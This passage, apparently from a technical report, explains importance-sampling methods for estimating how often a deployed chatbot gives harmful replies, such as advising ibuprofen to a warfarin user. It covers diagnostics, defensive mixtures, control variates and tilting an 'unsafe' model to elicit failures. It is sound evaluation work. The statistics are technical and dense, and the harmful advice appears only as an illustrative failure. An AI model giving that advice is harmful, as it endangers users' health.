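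The journal version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) notes that importance weights routinely have heavy tails when the proposal captures some aspect of the target poorly. If the proposal covers a region so poorly that no draw lands there, the sampled weights have no heavy tail.

Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a version of the check for the specific function being estimated. If the function can be zero, they multiply each weight by √(1 + f²) before fitting. For a failure indicator, this factor is 1 for harmless cases and about 1.41 for failures. The harmless cases in the running example still make up the entire tail, so the tester learns almost nothing about the failures. Fitting the curve to failing draws alone avoids this, but in the two-tailed example their weights never exceed the value at the edge of the upper tail, so that fit would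 show no problem either.

The same paper proposes replacing the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, which makes estimates more stable. The smoothing cannot make up for a missed region, because the method caps the smoothed weights at the largest weight in the sample.

Practical guides can make a good k̂ seem more reassuring than it is. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, advises that results can be trusted when k̂ is below 0.5. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) more carefully describes k̂ as a diagnostic of the estimate's likely properties based on the simulated points. Vehtari and colleagues wanted a generic check that needs only the observed weights, without further analysis of p and q. This makes k̂ convenient, but it also means that a class B failure can't affect k̂ unless it appears in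 the sample.

### Two sources of variance

Yang and colleagues separate the variance of the estimate into two parts, which makes it clearer what the sample fails to show. Let r be the proposal's total probability of failure, p_F the distribution of failures in deployment and q_F the distribution of failures under the proposal. Then

variance = (μ²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²(p_F‖q_F)/r ]

The first term in the brackets is event scarcity, which is large when the proposal seldom produces failures. The second is weight dispersion, which is large when the proposal produces failures in the wrong proportions. It uses the chi-square divergence:

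χ²(p_F‖q_F) = Σ p_F(z)²/q_F(z) − 1

In the running example, plain Monte Carlo has a scarcity of about 5,000 and no dispersion. The risk-tilted proposal reduces the scarcity to 1.5 but increases the dispersion to 3.6 million. In a typical sample, the tester can see the improvement in scarcity by counting the failures, but can't see the dispersion, because all the observed failures have the same weight and so the estimate of χ² is zero.

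Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a small artificial problem in which they know every probability. The proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region and rarely produces samples from the other. They draw many batches from it and estimate the chi-square divergence from each. Most batches contain no samples from the other side, and their estimates fall far below the true value. The chi-square divergence is therefore hardest to estimate when coverage is worst, because the failures that contribute most to it are the least likely to appear in a batch.

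On the same batches, estimates of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence cluster around the correct value:

D(q_F‖p_F) = Σ q_F(z) log[q_F(z)/p_F(z)]

This sum weights each failure by its probability under the proposal, so typical batches estimate it well, but a missed region adds almost nothing to it. The table below varies the proposal probability of class B in the running example and keeps class A's at 0.4.

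| Proposal probability of class B | Chi-square divergence | Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence | Chance of a class B draw in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 0.79 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,440 | 0.91 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.4 million | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| 0 | infinite | 0.92 | 0 |

The reverse divergence barely changes between the second row, where a test has a reasonable chance of finding class B, and the last row, where it has no chance.

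A value of 0.92 does at least show that the proportions are wrong, since a perfect proposal would score zero. But calculating it requires the true failure rate μ, which Yang and colleagues know because their problem is artificial, but a tester would not know. For a class A failure, the logarithm in the formula equals log[μ/(r·w)]. With the true rate of 20 in 100,000, this is log 2.5, or 0.92. With the tester's estimate of 8 in 100,000, it is log 1, or zero, so the underestimate makes the proposal look perfect.

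Yang and colleagues keep the proposal close to the original model with a penalty based on a version of the reverse divergence that compares the two models at every token and doesn't require μ. They adjust its strength using the effective sample size, aiming for 10% among failing draws once failures are common. If a batch misses class B completely, the effective sample size is 100%, and the method weakens the penalty. Yang and colleagues say they treat the effective sample size as rough feedback, and that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths."

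Yang and colleagues also criticise a common score for comparing estimators on problems with known answers, the average of (estimate/μ − 1)². An underestimate contributes a term of at most 1 to this average, whereas an estimate ten times too high contributes 81. In the running example, 100 repetitions would usually give a score of 0.36, although the long-run value is about 361. They instead measure how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the truth and report the 95th percentile, so that a severe underestimate counts as a severe error.

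### Whether the weights average to 1

To distinguish the two assistants described at the start of this section, the tester needs information from outside the sample. One source is the fact that deployment probabilities add up to 1:

average of w(z) under q = Σ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] = Σ p(z) = 1

If the proposal never samples from a region, the average weight falls short of 1 by that region's deployment probability. Comparing the average weight with 1 would therefore reveal the problem in Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, where the average is 1/2.

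In the running example, a typical run misses only 12 in 100,000 of the deployment distribution, so the expected average weight is 0.99988 instead of 1. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of that average is about 0.008, nearly 70 times the shortfall. The shortfall would reach twice the standard error only at about 185 million draws, and a sample that large would already contain about 18 class B failures.

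The check is more useful if the proposal also undersamples harmless conversations that resemble class B. Suppose that long, ordinary-looking histories make up 5% of deployment and all have a weight of 1,200. About two out of three runs would then contain none of them and have an average weight of around 0.95, six standard errors below 1. From such a run, the tester would learn that the proposal undersamples a sizeable part of deployment. If the tester draws from a log, p and q are available for every history, so the tester can measure the size of this part without sampling, by adding up the deployment shares of all histories with very large weights.

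However, none of this shows whether the neglected part contains failures. The average weight depends only on p and q, so it is the same for the safe assistant and the unsafe one. A tester who samples only the 5% of conversations flagged by a classifier will get an average of 0.05 whether or not the other 95% contain failures. A low average is therefore a reason to check the conversations that the proposal leaves out. An average close to 1 rules out a large gap in the coverage of deployment, but its uncertainty can easily exceed 1 in 10,000, so the proposal could still miss a failure region of that size.

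### Failures that the tester already knows about

A more direct check is to take a failure from an incident report or a red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to make the model misbehave) and calculate how likely the proposal was to produce it. The tester can compute the failure's weight as usual, from the token ratios or the log's draw probabilities, even if the proposal never produced it.

Dividing a failure's weight by n gives the amount that one draw of it would add to the estimate. If this amount is much larger than the estimate, the proposal samples that kind of failure too rarely. Suppose a user reports the conversation about warfarin and ibuprofen. Its weight is 1,200, so a single draw would add 0.12 to an estimate of 0.00008. This one incident is therefore enough to show that the reported standard error is unreliable.

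A good result is weaker evidence, because it applies only to failures similar to the known ones. If the known failures were a random sample of deployment failures, a set of five would include at least one from class B 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But collections of past failures probably over-represent class A, and a user who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may never connect it with the assistant's advice. If the same people's ideas of danger shaped both the collection and the proposal, both will tend to miss the same failures.

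A proposal trained on past incidents will do well on those incidents because it was fitted to them. The tester should therefore check it on failures that weren't used to build it, preferably by holding out whole kinds of failure, since incidents held out at random will mostly be near copies of the training ones.

### Planted failures

The tester can also plant failures with a known deployment probability and check whether the test recovers that probability. For class B, a colleague could add an early mention of warfarin to a set of long histories, confirm that the assistant later recommends ibuprofen, and add these histories to the test log with a combined share of 12 in 100,000. The estimate for the planted failures should be close to that share, but it will almost certainly be zero if the proposal gives them a combined probability of 1 in 10 million.

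Yang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They trained a proposal to make a small language model produce the word "connect" more often, then used it to estimate the probabilities of events it hadn't been trained for, and compared the estimates with reference probabilities. Some of these events could also happen through other words, without "connect" appearing. The estimates were most accurate for "connect" alone and got worse as more alternatives were added. The error also grew when the event required other words as well as "connect". They call these results preliminary, and they chose harmless words as the events because their probabilities are easy to verify.

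A planted failure tests the proposal, the weights and the judge together. If the estimate is zero, the tester should check whether the proposal never drew the planted cases or the judge failed to recognise them. If the estimate is correct, the test works for that kind of failure. Ideally, the colleague who designs the planted cases should not know how the proposal was built, because someone who knows which topics the classifier covers may choose failures from those topics. Even then, the planted failures can include only kinds that somebody has thought of.

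## Theory of mixing the deployment distribution into the proposal

For some protection against failures that nobody has thought of, a tester can change the proposal so that a fixed share of the sample always comes from ordinary use. This is a defensive mixture. It draws each case from the deployment distribution with probability α and from the risk-tilted proposal otherwise, so its probability for a case z is

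q_α(z) = α p(z) + (1 − α) q(z)

Hesterberg (1995) described the technique in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. His main example was a model of a power company's oil stocks. The company burned oil only when its other sources fell short, and wanted to know how likely it was to run out in a winter. In his published, simplified model, the probability was about 0.003. He took half of 500 draws from normal conditions and half from a proposal tilted towards shortages, which gave about a twelfth of plain Monte Carlo's variance. He also noted that with the tilted proposal alone, the weights would have no upper limit, and that this might not be visible in the observed weights.

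Dobi and colleagues add a small constant c to every risk score at Pinterest, which has the same effect as a defensive mixture. Drawing logged items in proportion to p × (score + c) is the same as drawing them from a mixture with α = c/(average score + c), where the average is over deployment. With an average score of 0.01 and a c of 0.001, α is about 0.09.

### Two guarantees

The first guarantee is that no importance weight exceeds 1/α. Leaving out the second term of the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

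w_α(z) = p(z) / [α p(z) + (1 − α) q(z)] ≤ p(z) / [α p(z)] = 1/α

The second guarantee limits the variance. The average squared result of a single draw is

Σ q_α(z) w_α(z)² f(z) = Σ p(z) w_α(z) f(z) ≤ (1/α) Σ p(z) f(z) = μ/α

Subtracting μ² gives a variance of at most μ/α − μ², compared with μ − μ² for plain Monte Carlo. When failures are rare, μ² is negligible, so the mixture's variance is at most about 1/α times that of plain Monte Carlo. In *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, He and Owen (2014) bound the variance for any function f by (1/α)[σ_p² + (1 − α)μ²], where σ_p² is the variance of one plain draw. This equals the bound above when f is a failure indicator. The bound is intuitive because about αn of the n draws are plain Monte Carlo draws and the others can do little harm.

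Both guarantees require the tester to use the full mixture probability to weight every draw, whichever component it came from. A tester might instead give draws from deployment a weight of 1 and draws from the risk-tilted proposal a weight of p/q. That estimator is also unbiased, but class B draws from the risk-tilted proposal would again have a weight of 1,200. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, the true standard error in the running example would be about 360 in 100,000, only slightly lower than the 380 for the risk-tilted proposal alone.

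The mixture can also be worse than the risk-tilted proposal if that proposal was already good. Owen (2018) warns in his lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that the mixture's variance has no bound relative to that of the original proposal. For instance, an ideal proposal has no variance, and mixing anything into it adds some. But the loss is small for this purpose. Since q_α is at least (1 − α)q, the average squared result grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). The relative standard error therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − α), plus at most √[α/((1 − α)n)]. For α = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, the increase is at most about 5% of the existing error plus 0.3% of the failure rate.

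Hesterberg used a simulation with a known answer to measure how much mixing increases the error. He estimated the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws per estimate. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 0.068 with a well-chosen tilted proposal and 0.075 after he replaced 10% of the draws with draws from the standard normal itself. Replacing half of them raised it to 0.13, still far below the 2.475 of plain Monte Carlo.

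### The running example with a mixture

With α = 0.1, the probability of drawing a class B failure rises from 1 in 10 million to

0.1 × 0.00012 + 0.9 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0000121

Mixing makes class B failures about 120 times more likely per draw, and nearly all of them come from the plain draws. The weight of a class B failure falls from 1,200 to about 9.9. But 10,000 draws contain only 0.12 class B failures on average, so about 89% of runs still contain none. Those runs give almost the same estimate and reported standard error as before mixing.

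The estimate changes much more in runs that do contain a class B failure. One such draw adds 9.9/10,000, or about 99 in 100,000, so the tester reports roughly 107 in 100,000 with a standard error of 99. This estimate is five times too high, but its standard error now gives a fair idea of the uncertainty. The tester is also less likely to dismiss it as a bug than the 12% estimate that the risk-tilted proposal would have given, and can read the conversation that caused it.

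The table shows how the results depend on α, where α = 0 is the risk-tilted proposal alone and α = 1 is plain Monte Carlo.

| α | Weight of a class B failure | Chance that 10,000 draws miss class B | True standard error with 10,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing class B | Draws for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 380 in 100,000 | 30 million | 360 million |
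| 0.1 | 9.9 | 89% | 35 in 100,000 | 250,000 | 3 million |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 55% | 15 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 14 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 500,000 |

The mixture with α = 0.1 is a large improvement on the risk-tilted proposal, but it needs six times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo to estimate the total failure rate. The guarantee limits this factor to ten. The actual factor is lower because class B makes up only 60% of the failures and the mixture estimates the rate of the other 40% very precisely.

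So the mixture removes the enormous weights, but failures that the risk-tilted proposal neglects, such as class B, still have to be drawn from deployment. Finding one takes as long as in plain Monte Carlo, plus the time spent on the other draws. The same is true in the two-tailed example of Arief and colleagues. With limits of 4 and −3.6 and α = 0.1, about 85% of runs of 10,000 draws still miss the lower tail. A single draw from that tail now adds about 0.001 to the estimate, whereas with the tilted proposal alone it would have added more than 500,000.

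In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about another safeguard. They build proposals from several normal distributions and prevent any of them from becoming too narrow, which guarantees a finite variance. They stress that a finite variance doesn't guarantee an accurate or representative estimate from a fixed number of draws.

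### What control variates add

He and Owen explain a refinement by Owen and Zhou (2000) that removes the risk of spoiling a good proposal. It uses a control variate, a quantity whose true average the tester knows. When the sample average of that quantity differs from the true average, the tester can correct the estimate for the part of its error that is correlated with the difference.

For a mixture, the known quantity is q(z)/q_α(z). Its average under the mixture is Σ q(z), which is 1. The corrected estimate is

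estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(zᵢ) f(zᵢ) − β q(zᵢ)] / q_α(zᵢ) + β

For any fixed β, the term the tester subtracts has mean β, so adding β back keeps the estimator unbiased. The tester chooses β by ordinary regression of the weighted results on q/q_α, which introduces a bias that is negligible in large samples. The ratio p/q_α would work equally well, but using both adds nothing because either one determines the other.

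With the best β, the variance of the estimate is at most the smaller of

σ_p²/(αn) and σ_q²/((1 − α)n)

where σ_q² is the variance of one draw from the risk-tilted proposal. The first is the variance of plain Monte Carlo with αn draws, and the second is that of the risk-tilted proposal with (1 − α)n draws. The tester therefore does at least as well as if they had kept only the draws from the better component, without having to know which one that is.

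The regression usually improves estimates of rare failures only slightly. In Hesterberg's simulation with 10% plain draws, it reduced the mean squared error for the 1% event from 0.075 to 0.073. For the opposite 99% event, it reduced the error from 579 to 0.073. Without the regression, the estimate of a common event depends heavily on whether the weights happen to average 1, and the regression corrects for this. A tester who also wants to estimate the share of safe replies from the same sample should therefore use it.

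In the running example, control variates reduce the true variance by only about 0.15%, but they reduce the reported standard error much more, which is misleading. A typical run contains only class A failures and harmless cases. If all harmless cases have the same weight, as in the previous section, the data consist of two distinct points, and a regression line passes through both exactly. The tester would report 8 in 100,000 with a standard error of zero. Real weights vary more, but the regression can still remove only the variation in the sample, which in a typical run includes none from class B.

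### An upper limit that allows for missed failures

A mixture also lets the tester calculate how large a missed region could be. The tester relies on importance sampling only where the proposal covers deployment reasonably well, and on the plain draws everywhere else:

1. Before sampling, choose a threshold t and define the poorly covered region R as all cases with p(z)/q(z) above t.
2. Draw exactly αn cases from deployment and the remaining cases from the risk-tilted proposal.
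3. Estimate the failure probability outside R by importance sampling.
4. Count the failures inside R among the plain draws, and calculate an upper limit on their probability.
5. Add the two results.

Fixing the number of plain draws, instead of leaving it to chance, is good practice for any mixture. Hesterberg recommends this because it can only reduce the variance.

If m plain draws contain no failure inside R, the same rule of thumb gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/m. The exact limit is the u that solves (1 − u)^m = 0.05.

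This is a case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which Angell and colleagues use to describe the uncertainty of their brute-force estimates. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, m is 1,000 and the limit is about 300 in 100,000. The tester should therefore report about 8 in 100,000 for the failures that the proposal covers well, and up to 300 in 100,000 for all others. The second number is about 37 times the first, which is disappointing after 10,000 draws, but the true rate of 20 in 100,000 lies below the limit.

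The limit holds for any kind of failure inside R, provided that the 1,000 plain draws represent deployment, the judge recognises the failures, and the tester fixes R before seeing the results. A tester who chose R afterwards could draw its boundary to leave out a failure, and the 95% would no longer be valid.

The threshold t should be low, because importance sampling can also miss failures just outside R. If none of 9,000 draws from the risk-tilted proposal is a particular kind of failure, that kind probably has a proposal probability below 3/9,000. Outside R, its deployment probability is at most t times as large, so the limit is about 3 in 100,000 when t = 0.1. When t = 10, the limit is over 300 in 100,000, and the importance sampling part is no more reliable than the binomial part. A low threshold puts more of the deployment distribution inside R, but this raises the binomial limit only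 if the plain draws then contain a failure there. For 95% combined confidence, the tester also has to split the 5% error rate between the two parts. An even split raises the binomial limit to about 370 in 100,000.

A tester who draws from a log can sometimes do much better by adding up the deployment share of R and taking the 1,000 plain draws from R alone. Suppose, as in the previous section, that long, ordinary-looking histories with a weight of 1,200 make up 5% of deployment, and that they make up all of R. Then 0.24% of the cases in R are class B failures, and 1,000 draws from R will include at least one about 91% of the time. If they include none, the upper limit is 5% of 300 in 100,000, or 15 in 100,000. The improvement depends on R being small. A classifier that gives low scores to everything except openly risky topics could leave 95% of deployment in R, and drawing from R alone would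 then be hardly better than drawing from all of deployment.

### Choosing α

Hesterberg generally uses α between 0.1 and 0.5, and Owen suggests 1/10 or 1/2. Hesterberg recommends a larger value when the tilted proposal poorly approximates the ideal one, or when the tester wants to estimate several quantities from the same sample. A smaller value is suitable when the tester mainly wants a precise estimate of one small probability.

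For chatbots, there is a good case for the upper end of this range. In the running example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the standard error of the class A estimate from 0.11 to 0.16 in 100,000, which makes no practical difference. It also lowers the binomial limit from 300 to 60 in 100,000 when no failures turn up in R. Adding the 8 in 100,000 for class A gives 68 in 100,000. With plain Monte Carlo for all 10,000 draws, the tester would expect two failures, which give a 95% upper limit of 63 in 100,000. With α = 0.5, the tester therefore gets almost the same upper limit as from plain Monte Carlo, plus a precise estimate of class A.

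No choice of α helps much when failures are too rare for plain Monte Carlo to find. Suppose the missed region has a deployment probability of 1 in 100 million. Even with α = 0.5, a test of 10,000 draws has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching it through the plain draws. A hit would add about 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, which is 20,000 times the region's true probability. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the mixture is not much worse than plain Monte Carlo, which would almost certainly miss the region.

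Choosing α from the data can remove the protection that the plain draws provide. He and Owen prove that the variance is a convex function of the mixing probabilities, so any local minimum is also the global one, and they propose estimating the best probabilities from a preliminary sample. In the running example, the best α is about 0.99, because class A needs very few draws and class B needs as many plain draws as possible. But if the preliminary sample contains no class B failures, the plain draws seem to contribute nothing, and the estimated best α is zero. Hesterberg describes an extreme case in which the tester can choose any proposal at all, and the one with the lowest estimated variance produces only cases already in the preliminary sample. A tester who tunes the mixture should therefore set a minimum for α beforehand and keep to it whatever the preliminary results are.

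The next section covers mixtures of several risk-tilted proposals, which can also include the deployment distribution as one component.

### Mixing whole replies or single tokens

When a tester tilts the model's replies, there are two ways to mix. One is to choose a model at random before each reply and let it write the whole reply. The deployed model does this with probability α, and the unsafe model with probability 1 − α. The probability of a reply x in context c is then

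α p(x|c) + (1 − α) q(x|c)

and its weight is at most 1/α, however long it is. To calculate the weight, the tester needs the probability of the complete reply under both models, including for replies that the deployed model wrote.

Angell and colleagues mix at every token instead. For each position in the reply, they combine the next-token probabilities of the two models:

(1 − α) q(next token | text so far) + α p(next token | text so far)

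Here the ratio for each token is at most 1/α. A reply of T tokens multiplies T such ratios, so the guarantee for the whole reply is only

w ≤ (1/α)^T

For α = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the limit is about 10³⁰, whereas mixing whole replies gives a limit of 2.

Angell and colleagues point out that any α above zero makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the deployed model from the proposal finite. That is correct, but the divergence can still be as high as T log(1/α), about 69 in this example. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the number of draws required grows with the exponential of the divergence, which at 69 is again about 10³⁰.

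This is a worst case, in which the unsafe model gives almost no probability to any token of the reply. Two versions of the same model agree about most tokens, so typical weights are far smaller. If they disagree completely at five tokens and agree everywhere else, the weight is at most 2⁵, or 32. Mixing also slows the growth caused by small disagreements. If each token has a ratio p/q of 1.05, as in the earlier example, token-level mixing with α = 0.5 reduces it to about 1.024. This lowers the weight of a 200-token reply from about 17,000 to about 124, and that of a 400-token reply from about 300 million to about 15,000. However, the weight still grows exponentially with length.

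Token-level mixing serves a different purpose from a defensive mixture. Angell and colleagues use it to keep the unsafe model close to the deployed one, which reduces the variance for the kinds of harm that the unsafe model produces. They choose α and the steering strength together by testing a grid of settings on a subset of the queries and keeping the one that gives the highest weighted log probability to the harmful replies in a preliminary sample. Harmful replies missing from this sample don't affect the choice, so the problem with tuning α applies here too. The tester can combine the two kinds of mixing by first mixing at the token level to build a good unsafe model, then letting the deployed model write a fixed share of the replies from start to finish. The second step restores the limit of 1/α.

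The same reasoning applies to conversations. If a tester chooses between the two models separately at each of ten turns, with α = 0.5, the limit on the weights is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Choosing once for the entire conversation keeps the limit at 2. Similarly, a tester who tilts both contexts and replies should make a single random choice for both. With two separate choices and α = 0.1 for each, both select deployment in only 1% of cases, and weights can reach 100.

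### Switching models and truncated sampling

Angell and colleagues also limit the weights by switching models partway through a reply. The unsafe model writes the first few tokens and the deployed model writes the rest, so only those first tokens contribute to the weight. In the example with a ratio of 1.05 per token, switching after 20 tokens gives a weight of about 2.7, however long the reply becomes.

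Switching works best for failures that the opening largely decides, such as whether the model refuses a request or starts to comply. If the mistake comes later, for example when a harmless-looking answer about back pain ends by recommending ibuprofen, the proposal produces that reply about as often as deployment does, so switching has little effect on how often the tester sees it. Switching also sets no fixed limit on the weight. If the unsafe model would hardly ever write a particular opening, every reply that begins that way keeps a large weight.

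A further complication is that many systems use truncated sampling, which draws only from the most likely next tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95, and gives all others a probability of exactly zero.

If the tester truncates the unsafe model more strictly than the deployed one, the proposal may be unable to produce some replies that occur in deployment. Suppose the deployed model gives the word "ibuprofen" a probability of 3% at some point in a reply, while the unsafe model gives it 1% and truncation removes it. The proposal then misses every failure that depends on that word at that point. Mixing whole replies fixes this because the deployed model can still write the missing ones. Mixing at the token level also fixes it, but only if the tester truncates each model before mixing. If the tester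 mixes first, the word may have a combined probability of 2% and be truncated again.

Truncation in the deployed model causes no bias as long as the tester calculates p from the truncated probabilities. Using the full probabilities gives an estimate for a system that samples differently from the deployed one. Even with the correct p, truncation can waste many draws, because a reply from the unsafe model has a weight of zero if it contains even one token that the deployed model could not have chosen. If each token has a 1% chance of being such a token, about 87% of 200-token replies have a weight of zero. If the proposal switches to the deployed model after 20 tokens, about 18% do, because the deployed model writes the rest under its own truncation.

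## Theory and simulations of combining several proposals

With a defensive mixture, the tester finds class B failures no faster than with plain Monte Carlo. To find them faster, the tester needs a second proposal that draws them often. Multiple importance sampling combines draws from several proposals in one estimate, so one proposal can supply the failures that another misses. Simulations show that this works very well when the proposals together reach every important kind of failure, but it is hard to know whether they do.

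### Weighting each draw by the whole mixture

Suppose the tester draws nⱼ cases from each of J proposals, n cases in total. The usual way to combine them is the balance heuristic, which Veach and Guibas published in 1995. It gives every draw the weight

w(z) = p(z) / [α₁q₁(z) + … + α_J q_J(z)], with αⱼ = nⱼ/n

and averages w(z) f(z) over all n draws. The weight depends only on the case, whichever proposal produced it. A defensive mixture is the special case in which one of the proposals is the deployment distribution. Veach and Guibas worked in computer graphics, where each proposal traces a different kind of path that light can take to the viewer. He and Owen note that the method was among the contributions named in Veach's technical Oscar in 2014.

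In the running example, the tester could add a proposal that favours long histories with a medical detail near the start and a health question near the end:

| | Deployment probability | Probability under proposal 1 | Probability under proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 8 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 10 million |
| Class B | 12 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 |

With 5,000 draws from each proposal, a typical run contains about 2,000 class A failures and 1,500 class B failures. The mixture gives class A a probability of 0.2 and class B a probability of 0.15, so their weights are 0.0004 and 0.0008. The estimate is

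(2,000 × 0.0004 + 1,500 × 0.0008) / 10,000 = 0.0002

which is the true rate of 20 in 100,000. The standard error is about 0.3 in 100,000.

A tester might instead divide p by the probability under the one proposal that produced the draw. The weights are then 0.0002 for class A and 0.0004 for class B, and the estimate is

(2,000 × 0.0002 + 1,500 × 0.0004) / 10,000 = 0.0001

Each proposal misses one class of failure, so the first estimates the total failure rate as 8 in 100,000 and the second as 12 in 100,000. The tester should add these two numbers but has averaged them. The result, 10 in 100,000, is half the true rate, although the sample contains thousands of failures of both classes. With J proposals that each cover a different class and receive equal numbers of draws, the same mistake gives 1/J of the true rate.

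The average over many runs is still correct, for the same reason as with a single proposal. In about one run in 1,000, one of the proposals produces a failure from the class it neglects, with a weight of 800 or 1,200. The true standard error is therefore about 320 per 100,000, but in a typical run the tester would report 0.15 per 100,000.

He and Owen show that the tester can divide each case among the proposals in any proportions that add up to 1, as long as a proposal that can't produce the case gets none of it. Weighting each draw by its own proposal amounts to giving each proposal half of every case. If proposal 1 could never produce class B, this would break the rule and bias the estimator. The balance heuristic divides a case in proportion to αⱼqⱼ(z), so a proposal that almost never produces the case gets almost none of it. Veach proved that no other division can have much lower variance.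 In the example, the difference is at most (0.2 in 100,000)².

As with a defensive mixture, the tester has to know the probability of every draw under every proposal. For logged conversations, the tester looks up J probabilities for each draw. For tilted replies, each of the J models must score every reply. Conversations that human red-teamers make up have no known probability, so the tester cannot include them in the mixture.

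### Covering every dominating point

Arief and colleagues prove that a mixture is efficient if it covers every dominating point, meaning the most likely failure in each separate part of the failure region. When the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the most likely failure is the failing point closest to the origin. The tester can find the whole set as follows:

1. Take the failing point a closest to the origin, and draw a flat boundary through it at right angles to the line from the origin to a.
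2. Set aside all failures on or beyond that boundary.
3. If any failures remain, take the closest of them and repeat.

The proposal is then a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, with any positive mixing proportions. The theorem covers most inputs without heavy tails and requires some conditions on the shape of the failure region. The average squared weighted result divided by μ² then grows only polynomially as failure becomes rarer, so a moderate number of draws is enough.

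The proof rests on a limit on the weights. For a failure x that belongs to dominating point a, with mixing proportion α, the other components can only reduce the weight, so

w(x) ≤ p(x) / [α q(x)] = (1/α) exp(−‖a‖²/2) exp(−a·(x − a))

Because x lies on or beyond the boundary through a, the product a·(x − a) is never negative and the last factor is at most 1. Every failure therefore has a small weight. If the tester leaves out a dominating point, this bound on the weight no longer holds for the failures that belong to that point.

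In the earlier two-tailed example, the system fails above 4 or below −3.6, and these two limits are the dominating points. A proposal that covered only the first gave a sixth of the true failure probability. With half the draws centred on each point, no failing draw has a weight above about 0.003, and ten thousand draws estimate the true probability with a standard error of about 2.5%.

The guarantee therefore depends on knowledge that the tester lacks. He and Owen write that, in applications such as power systems, the proposals can represent "all of the specific failure mechanisms of which we are aware." A chatbot tester can also use proposals that represent known mechanisms, but the theorem does not help with unknown ones. Conversations also have no built-in distance from an origin that the tester could use to search for the next dominating point.

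The number of dominating points can also be large. Arief and colleagues consider a system with five inputs that fails whenever the input point is more than a set distance from the origin. The boundary of the failure region is a sphere, and every point on it is equally likely, so there are infinitely many dominating points. They fitted mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions to a case with a failure probability of about 1.2 in 100 million. All three mixtures underestimated the probability, and their reported errors were small once the sample exceeded 20,000 draws. Using more components reduced the shortfall somewhat. The chatbot equivalent would be many kinds of failure, each too rare to be given its own proposal.

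### A simulation with components at every failure region

He and Owen tested a mixture on a problem with three normal inputs and eight failure regions, one for each combination of the inputs' signs. Each region is one-sixteenth as probable as the next largest, so the largest accounts for about 94% of the total failure probability of 6.67 in 100,000. The mixture had twelve normal components centred on the origin and twelve on each of the eight corners where failures begin. The variances at each centre ranged from 1/50 to 50 because a real tester might not know the right one. The deployment distribution was the 109th component.

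They first drew 10,000 cases with equal shares for all components, used these to estimate the best shares, and then drew 100,000 more. They repeated the experiment 5,000 times. The results were excellent:

| Shares of the 109 components | Average estimate | Variance reduction compared with plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.669 in 100,000 | 65 times |
| Estimated from the first sample | 6.668 in 100,000 | 1,664 times |

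The reported errors were also accurate, with the actual squared error within about 2% of the reported one on average. The optimised mixture took about 84% of its draws from two components centred on the corner of the largest region. As a precaution, every component kept at least a tenth of the share it would get if the draws were split equally. By their theorem on minimum shares, this can raise the variance by at most about 11%.

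The experiment shows how much a tester gains when every failure region has a good proposal and the only problem is to sort these from about a hundred poor ones. It doesn't test what happens when a region has no component. Even if He and Owen had left out the component at the largest region's corner, they would probably still have found that region, because three dimensions are few enough for a wide distribution to reach everywhere. About 6.5% of draws from the component centred on the origin with a variance of 50 land there. With 100 inputs, a distribution centred on the origin would produce any particular combination of signs only once in about 10³⁰ draws, however wide it was.

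### How adaptive methods settle on one type of failure

Instead of listing the failure regions beforehand, a tester can let the proposal learn from its own draws. The best-known way is the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of cases from the current proposal and score how close each one comes to failure.
2. Keep the highest-scoring cases, for example the top 10%.
3. Refit the proposal so that it makes these cases as likely as possible, counting each one by its importance weight.
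4. Repeat, with a higher threshold each time, until the threshold reaches actual failure.

The method is meant to minimise D(p_F‖q), which is large when q misses a failure region, but the tester can estimate this divergence only from cases the current proposal has produced. A kind of failure absent from the batch doesn't affect the fit, and the refitted proposal may produce it even less often.

A chatbot tester could miss class B failures in the first round. Suppose the tester draws a first batch of 1,000 conversations from deployment, where 10% involve openly risky topics, and scores them with a classifier that looks for those topics. The roughly 100 conversations on risky topics fill the top 10%. The batch also contains about 50 of the long, ordinary-looking histories in which class B failures occur, but none ranks high enough to be kept. The refitted proposal then moves towards class A,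 and later rounds only refine that proposal.

Arief and colleagues observed silent underestimation in a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. They obtained the true values from a mixture that used full knowledge of the failure region. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions gave accurate results, but using two components requires the tester to suspect that there are two regions.

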